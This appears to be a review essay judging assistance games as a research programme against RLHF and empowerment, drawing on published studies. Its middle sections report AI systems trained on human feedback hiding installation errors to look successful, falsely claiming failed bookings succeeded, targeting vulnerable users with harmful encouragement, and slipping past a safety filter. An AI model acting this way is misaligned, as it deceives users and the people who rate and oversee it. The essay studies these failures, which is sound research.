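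(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01) ≈ 0.88.

Removing each of the remaining four blocks is now worth 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, so the assistant removes them.

The behaviour therefore follows from the shared payoff and the hidden θ, as long as the human tends to break wrong blocks. The human doesn't have to be a player, and the 2014 helper of Fern and colleagues would have done the same if anyone could have solved a game this large. The behaviour wasn't new either, since *Learning Robot Objectives* had already treated a person's physical corrections as evidence of what she wanted.

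The training setup included much of what the behaviour needs. The assistant earned a point for every wrong block it removed and learned from the true blueprint. The simulated human planned ahead for reward, so it had a reason to break wrong blocks. The researchers didn't write a rule for corrections, so "emergent" is a fair description of the programming. But the core implied the behaviour, so its appearance in training was unsurprising. The evidence from real players is also informal, because participants praised the assistant for the behaviour but the study doesn't report how often it happened.

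The human study counts for more. An assistant that solved the game saved real people work, and it might not have. But the 2014 model already implied that such a helper would be useful, and the study doesn't separate the value of the game from the value of a good goal prediction. The study gives the programme some empirical support without confirming anything new, so AssistanceZero is mainly a repair. The limit of 63% is mathematical progress. This limit also weakens the strong form of the 2016 forecast, that people will teach as the optimal policies prescribe, because in some games no efficient method can reliably find those policies.

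The small cooking study tested whether an assistant does better with real people when it expects them to teach. This claim is more distinctive than the one tested in the Minecraft study because it depends on treating the human as a player in the game. If a larger study clearly confirmed it, that would be empirical progress by the strictest reading of Lakatos, but for now the evidence comes from 12 volunteers, and the advantage was significant in only the hardest of four conditions.

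## How the rival approaches did over the same years

By Lakatos's standard, a verdict on assistance games also depends on how their rivals did. The main rival is RLHF, which became the standard way to train assistants during the same years. A smaller rival, empowerment, aims to give a person more control over what happens without trying to work out what she wants.

### How RLHF became the standard

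In RLHF, people compare two pieces of a system's behaviour, such as two replies to the same question, and pick the one they prefer. The usual assumption is that a person picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂))),

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two and β measures how reliably she chooses. If β is 1 and people pick the first 73% of the time, its reward must be 1 higher. Enough comparisons reveal every such difference, and the differences are all a system needs to find the best policy.

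*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) traces reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on a stream of human preferences while the system learned to act on that model. Other researchers then adapted RLHF to language models. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the models that companies have fine-tuned with RLHF or its variants.

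In RLHF, the person only judges what the system does and doesn't act alongside it, so nobody has to predict how she will respond. An assistance game needs such a prediction for everything the assistant might do, which is much harder to supply than a set of comparisons. Lang and colleagues and Ellis and colleagues point out that RLHF is a special case of an assistance game in which the human acts only to give information about the reward. That is correct, but RLHF's success does not count in the programme's favour, because describing a rival method in the programme's terms does not predict anything new.

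One researcher who worked on assistance games in those years has since said that they lost out because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and because the theory yielded little. By 2022, the field had settled on a much cruder method that included neither a human acting alongside the machine nor explicit uncertainty about what the human wants.

*AssistanceZero* accepts that the first complaint was true in the past, but argues that the difficulty was computational. Its assistant handled far more possible goals than any earlier one and helped real players. This answers the complaint well for block-building games, but nobody yet knows whether it carries over to language models. The second complaint looks too harsh, given the surprising theorems of 2024 and 2025 on assistants that hide things from people or bypass them. However, it is hard to name a training method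 that came out of those theorems.

Wide use is also a poor measure of a method's merit. In 2016, the most impressive AI systems played games and had no information about human wishes, so it made sense to study a machine that had to learn θ almost from scratch. Language models changed the problem, because they learn a great deal about what people usually mean before anybody gives them feedback. This made RLHF, a crude method, much more effective, but its inventors can't take credit for that improvement. How much RLHF itself contributes is also uncertain, since *AssistanceZero* cites evidence that supervised fine-tuning alone often does nearly as well.

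Still, adoption provides some evidence. Far more people have used systems trained with RLHF than systems built on assistance games, so RLHF's failures are much better known.

### When the judge sees only part of the work

Lang and colleagues studied what a system learns from RLHF when people judge work they can only partly see. The person sees some observations, forms a belief about what happened, and compares results by how good she believes they are. The standard algorithm assumes she saw everything, so it learns to value whatever looks good to her.

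Their main example is an assistant that installs CUDA, software that Emmons and colleagues later used in their own examples. The assistant can hide error messages from the log. To illustrate its incentive with invented numbers, suppose a successful installation is worth 6 and a failed one −4, and hiding errors always subtracts 1. The person rating the assistant gives a visible failure −4. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, either the assistant skipped the installation, which is worth 0, or it failed and hid the errors, which is worth −5. If she thinks these equally likely, she rates the empty log at −2.5. Successes look the same to her whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. So hiding raises her rating by 1.5 whenever an installation fails, while making the true result worse by 1. Hiding lowers her rating only if she thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above 0.8.

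They also proved a general result, for cases where the same events always produce the same observations. Write J for the true average reward of a policy and J_obs for the average as it appears to the person. The gap between them is

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻,

where E⁺ is how much she overestimates on average and E⁻ is how much she underestimates. Now suppose RLHF settles on a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse. J_obs has gone up and J has gone down, so E⁺ − E⁻ must have grown. Either she overestimates more than before, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or she underestimates less, at the expense of real results, which they call overjustification. A doctoral student overjustifies if he spends his whole weekly hour with his supervisor going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

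The paper tested its theory in tiny simulations, with a formula in place of the person. In the CUDA example, the system began to hide errors exactly where the calculation predicted. In a second example, about overlong logs, the results in four settings differed from the calculation.

Lang and colleagues gave the algorithm information about what the person can see and how she interprets it. It then found the best policy in three of four test cases where standard RLHF had failed, though they attribute one of the three to luck. The algorithm had an exact account of the person's beliefs, which no company has for its annotators. Even with such an account, some feedback is ambiguous. A successful installation looks the same to her with or without the hiding trick, so her comparisons can't reveal that she dislikes the trick.

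### Manipulating the people who give feedback

Companies can also train models on ratings from ordinary users, which are free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and give a thumbs up or down. They then trained the Llama model on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

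The conversations began from 128,000 different prompts in four settings:

| Setting | Starting prompts | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Users describe a temptation, such as drugs or violence | 76,800 | To encourage users who reward encouragement |
| Users ask for a booking, but the booking tool fails | 12,800 | To claim success, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Users ask whether to try something harmful | 25,600 | To leave out the risks |
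| Users ask about politics | 12,800 | To agree with extreme views |

The behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the temptation setting, it appeared even when only 2% of the users would reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and behaved properly with everyone else.

Training pushes in this direction, but only slightly. Suppose good advice earns 1 from ordinary users and −1 from the vulnerable 2%, while bad advice earns the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average. Giving each user the advice she rewards earns 1, only 0.04 more. A model that treats 98% of people well will also look fine in most tests. When 2% of users were vulnerable, standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

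Williams and colleagues tried the obvious safeguards, with disappointing results. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful advice, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved scores on the standard tests. They also had another language model filter out conversations in which the assistant behaved badly. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and learned to cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York, and the filter was worse at catching this. When they let a model reason in private before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

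All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the users' reactions were unrealistic. They point to a study with real people that Wen and colleagues published at about the same time. It found similar but milder effects, with systems learning to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right.

### Did assistance theory see this coming?

*AssistanceZero* cites both papers as reasons to replace RLHF. If researchers had used assistance games to predict these failures, the failures would count in the programme's favour.

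There is little sign that assistance-game researchers anticipated that systems trained on human feedback would deceive their evaluators. The 2016 paper came out a year before modern RLHF, and when Shah and colleagues compared assistance with reward learning in 2020, they discussed when a system should ask and when it should act, not deception. People training a simulated robot hand had already reported in 2017 that evaluators misread its movements, as Lang and colleagues mention. Williams and colleagues place their study in a line of work on "feedback tampering", the tendency of a system to influence the source of its reward.

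The 2016 game plays no part in explaining deception under RLHF, which weakens the programme's claim to credit for novelty of use, even though nobody devised the game for that purpose. The proof about partly informed judges needs only RLHF's own objective and a person who can't see everything, so someone who had never heard of assistance games could have written it.

The game does add the prediction that the same model would behave differently if its reward depended on the user's real goal. Researchers could easily test this in the booking setting by rewarding the assistant for actual bookings, hiding the tool's errors from the simulated user as before, and checking whether the assistant reports them. If it still lied, the programme would have a serious problem. If it became honest, the result would favour rewarding outcomes over approval, which many engineers would recommend anyway.

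### Where clarifying questions came from

Assistance games deserve more credit for clarifying questions. They imply that an assistant should ask when the answer is worth the trouble of asking, and Shah and colleagues worked this out in detail in 2020. RLHF, as companies usually apply it to language models, discourages questions because people rate one reply at a time.

Suppose a model guesses what a user means and is right 60% of the time. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, guessing scores 0.6 on average. Asking a question scores only 0.3, because it leaves the user without an answer. If the ratings cover only that turn, the model learns to guess. But if the question leads to the right answer in the next turn, and the delay subtracts 0.1, asking scores 0.9 over the whole conversation.

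Scoring single replies in RLHF gives a model too little reason to ask clarifying questions, and scoring the whole conversation is enough to fix this. *AssistanceZero* takes its complaint about single replies from Shani and colleagues, whose 2024 work extended RLHF to several turns, so the rival programme was already repairing the fault. The repair needs only a goal that the model can't see and a reward that arrives later, so assistance theory deserves credit at most for describing clarifying questions early.

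### Assistance games for language models

*AssistanceZero* ends with a plan for training language models in an assistance game. The players' actions are their messages in a conversation, and the hidden θ is a written task description that designers would draw from a large collection. One language model plays the user and sees the description, while the assistant sees only the conversation. At the end, another language model reads the description and judges whether the assistant completed the task. In a version for programmers, θ is a set of tests that the finished code should pass, some of them hidden even from the simulated user.

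The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, because the judge has a description of the task. This should deal with both tricks from the booking setting, since an assistant would fail if it lied about a booking or talked the user out of her trip. However, it would also fail if the user changed her mind for good reasons. The judge could also be mistaken. *AssistanceZero* proposes a judge about as capable as the assistant and claims only that there would be less incentive to deceive. A filter missed subtle manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiments, which is a reason for caution, although that filter screened for harm in general and did not have a description of the task.

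Several projects in 2026 came close to parts of this plan. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) is the closest. It takes real conversations from a large public collection and has a language model summarise what each user was trying to do. A simulated user then talks to the assistant for several turns, and a judge, given the summary, scores whether the assistant addressed the underlying goal. The assistant learns from the scores by reinforcement learning.

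These are nearly all the pieces of the plan, but the project describes the user as the environment's "transition function", so she is part of how the world responds to the assistant. The method is therefore closer to the 2014 helper than to the 2016 game, as is AssistanceZero's own training.

*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) simulates a user's beliefs and goals, generates replies that take them into account, and trains a model to imitate those replies without seeing the beliefs and goals. But imitation alone does not reward a model for gathering information it lacks.

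In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), a small assistant talks to a simulated user and receives a reward after every turn, either from a separate judge or from the simulator itself. All the trained assistants satisfied more items on a checklist of what a good reply should contain than the original model did. Rewards from the simulator worked better than rewards from the judge and needed much less computation. However, rewarding an assistant for satisfying a simulated user recreates the situation that Williams and colleagues warned about, so using the simulator's rewards gives up the plan's main safety advantage.

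By 2026, researchers were training language models on whole conversations with users whose goals are hidden from the model. Assistance theorists recommend this kind of training, but engineers could also have arrived at it by extending RLHF one step at a time.

### Helping without guessing the goal

Empowerment measures how much a person's actions affect what happens later. In the simplest case, it is the logarithm of the number of outcomes she can bring about. Someone who can reach four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, and someone in a locked room has none. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment opens doors for her without asking where she is going. It ignores a door that is too small for her and a second door into a room she can already reach, because neither adds an outcome.

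Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared this with inferring her goal. A simulated person on a grid tries to reach a certain square, but heavy blocks are in her way, and only the assistant can move them. When she started in the centre with blocks on all four sides, the results over 100 trials were:

| What the assistant does | Goal reached | Average steps when reached |
|---|---|---|
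| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the square the person wanted. She then waited next to it, the assistant learned nothing more from this, and the two were stuck. Empowerment avoided this but took nearly twice as many steps as inference with a good list of candidate goals. The comparison is a little unfair to assistance games, because an assistant that planned properly under uncertainty would try not to block squares she might want, and would treat her waiting as evidence of her goal.

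Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the site. It learned to land by reinforcement learning, either with or without a bonus for states from which the craft could still end up in many different positions. Participants landed successfully 17% of the time without the bonus and 33% with it (p < 0.0001), because the bonus had trained the copilot to keep the craft stable. They also found the task easier with the bonus, but did not report a clearly greater sense of control, which the method was meant to provide. If the bonus was too large, the copilot hovered instead of landing.

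The bonus in Lunar Lander was a rough substitute, since calculating empowerment takes too long in large environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives a faster method. It estimates how well the human's current action predicts later states, given how she actually behaves. The same paper proves a link to reward. If E is this empowerment, added up over time, and J is the average reward she earns, then

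√E ≤ (β/e) · J,

where e is about 2.72 and β is her reliability, as in the RLHF formula. An assistant that quadruples E therefore doubles the reward that the theorem guarantees her. The proof assumes that she looks far ahead, that she can reach every state, and that her possible goals are spread evenly over all of them. Real goals aren't spread evenly, and empowerment makes no use of patterns in them, such as the regularity of the Minecraft houses.

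In Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, the faster method scored 91.3 in a cramped kitchen with a simulated human, while an assistant that inferred the human's rewards scored 39.2. But an assistant that moved at random scored 69.3 in the same kitchen and about as well as reward inference in the other two. Beating a method that does no better than chance is weak evidence about assistance games. The researchers also warn that empowerment can conflict with what people want. For example, having a child leaves a couple with fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having one.

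Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to programming assistants, which often start with useful code and then write the wrong function. Their method, Empower, trains a model on existing human-written code. It picks a point in a program and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the next pieces are. Suppose the probabilities of the next four pieces, each given what comes before, are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. Their running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.31. If the threshold is 0.5, the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces and stop, which spares the programmer routine typing and leaves the less predictable choice to her.

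Eighteen programmers compared a model trained with Empower to a strong baseline. They preferred the Empower model 78% of the time (p = 0.015), accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and deleted 26% less of the code they had accepted. It also made 38% fewer suggestions. In tests with a simulated programmer, training with Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

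The autocomplete tool in the Minecraft study also acted only when it was confident, yet it built just 2.3% of the house. This approach may work better in programming because the next piece of code has a definite place and the programmer can immediately reject a bad suggestion.

Ellis and colleagues call empowerment a special case of assistance games in which empowerment replaces the human's reward. If the core is defined narrowly, empowerment is a rival, because the assistant no longer shares the human's payoff and has no θ to learn about. It does respectably by Lakatos's test. Du and colleagues predicted that real pilots would do better with a copilot that protected their options, and they did. Most extensions of the assistance game have no confirmed prediction about people.

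Assistance theory also gave some reason to expect this. An assistant that knows very little about θ should keep options open, as the robot did when it made a crust before it knew the filling. The two approaches disagree when the assistant has a good idea of what the person wants. Under assistance theory, it should then act on that idea, and the grid experiment suggests that this is right.

The rivalry is less sharp among the researchers, some of whom worked on more than one approach. Anca Dragan co-wrote the 2016 paper, AssistanceZero, all three empowerment papers and both papers on the failures of RLHF. Stuart Russell co-wrote the study of partly informed judges, and Micah Carroll, who shared first authorship of the manipulation study, played the expert helper in the Minecraft experiment. *Assistance games, assistive agents*, part of Shallow Review's online catalogue of AI safety research,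 lists assistance games and empowerment under one heading. Much of the case against RLHF therefore comes from people who were also developing alternatives to it. This makes the missing comparisons more noticeable, though it doesn't make the case wrong. The Minecraft study had no empowerment assistant, and the programmers never tried an assistant that inferred their goals and asked them questions.
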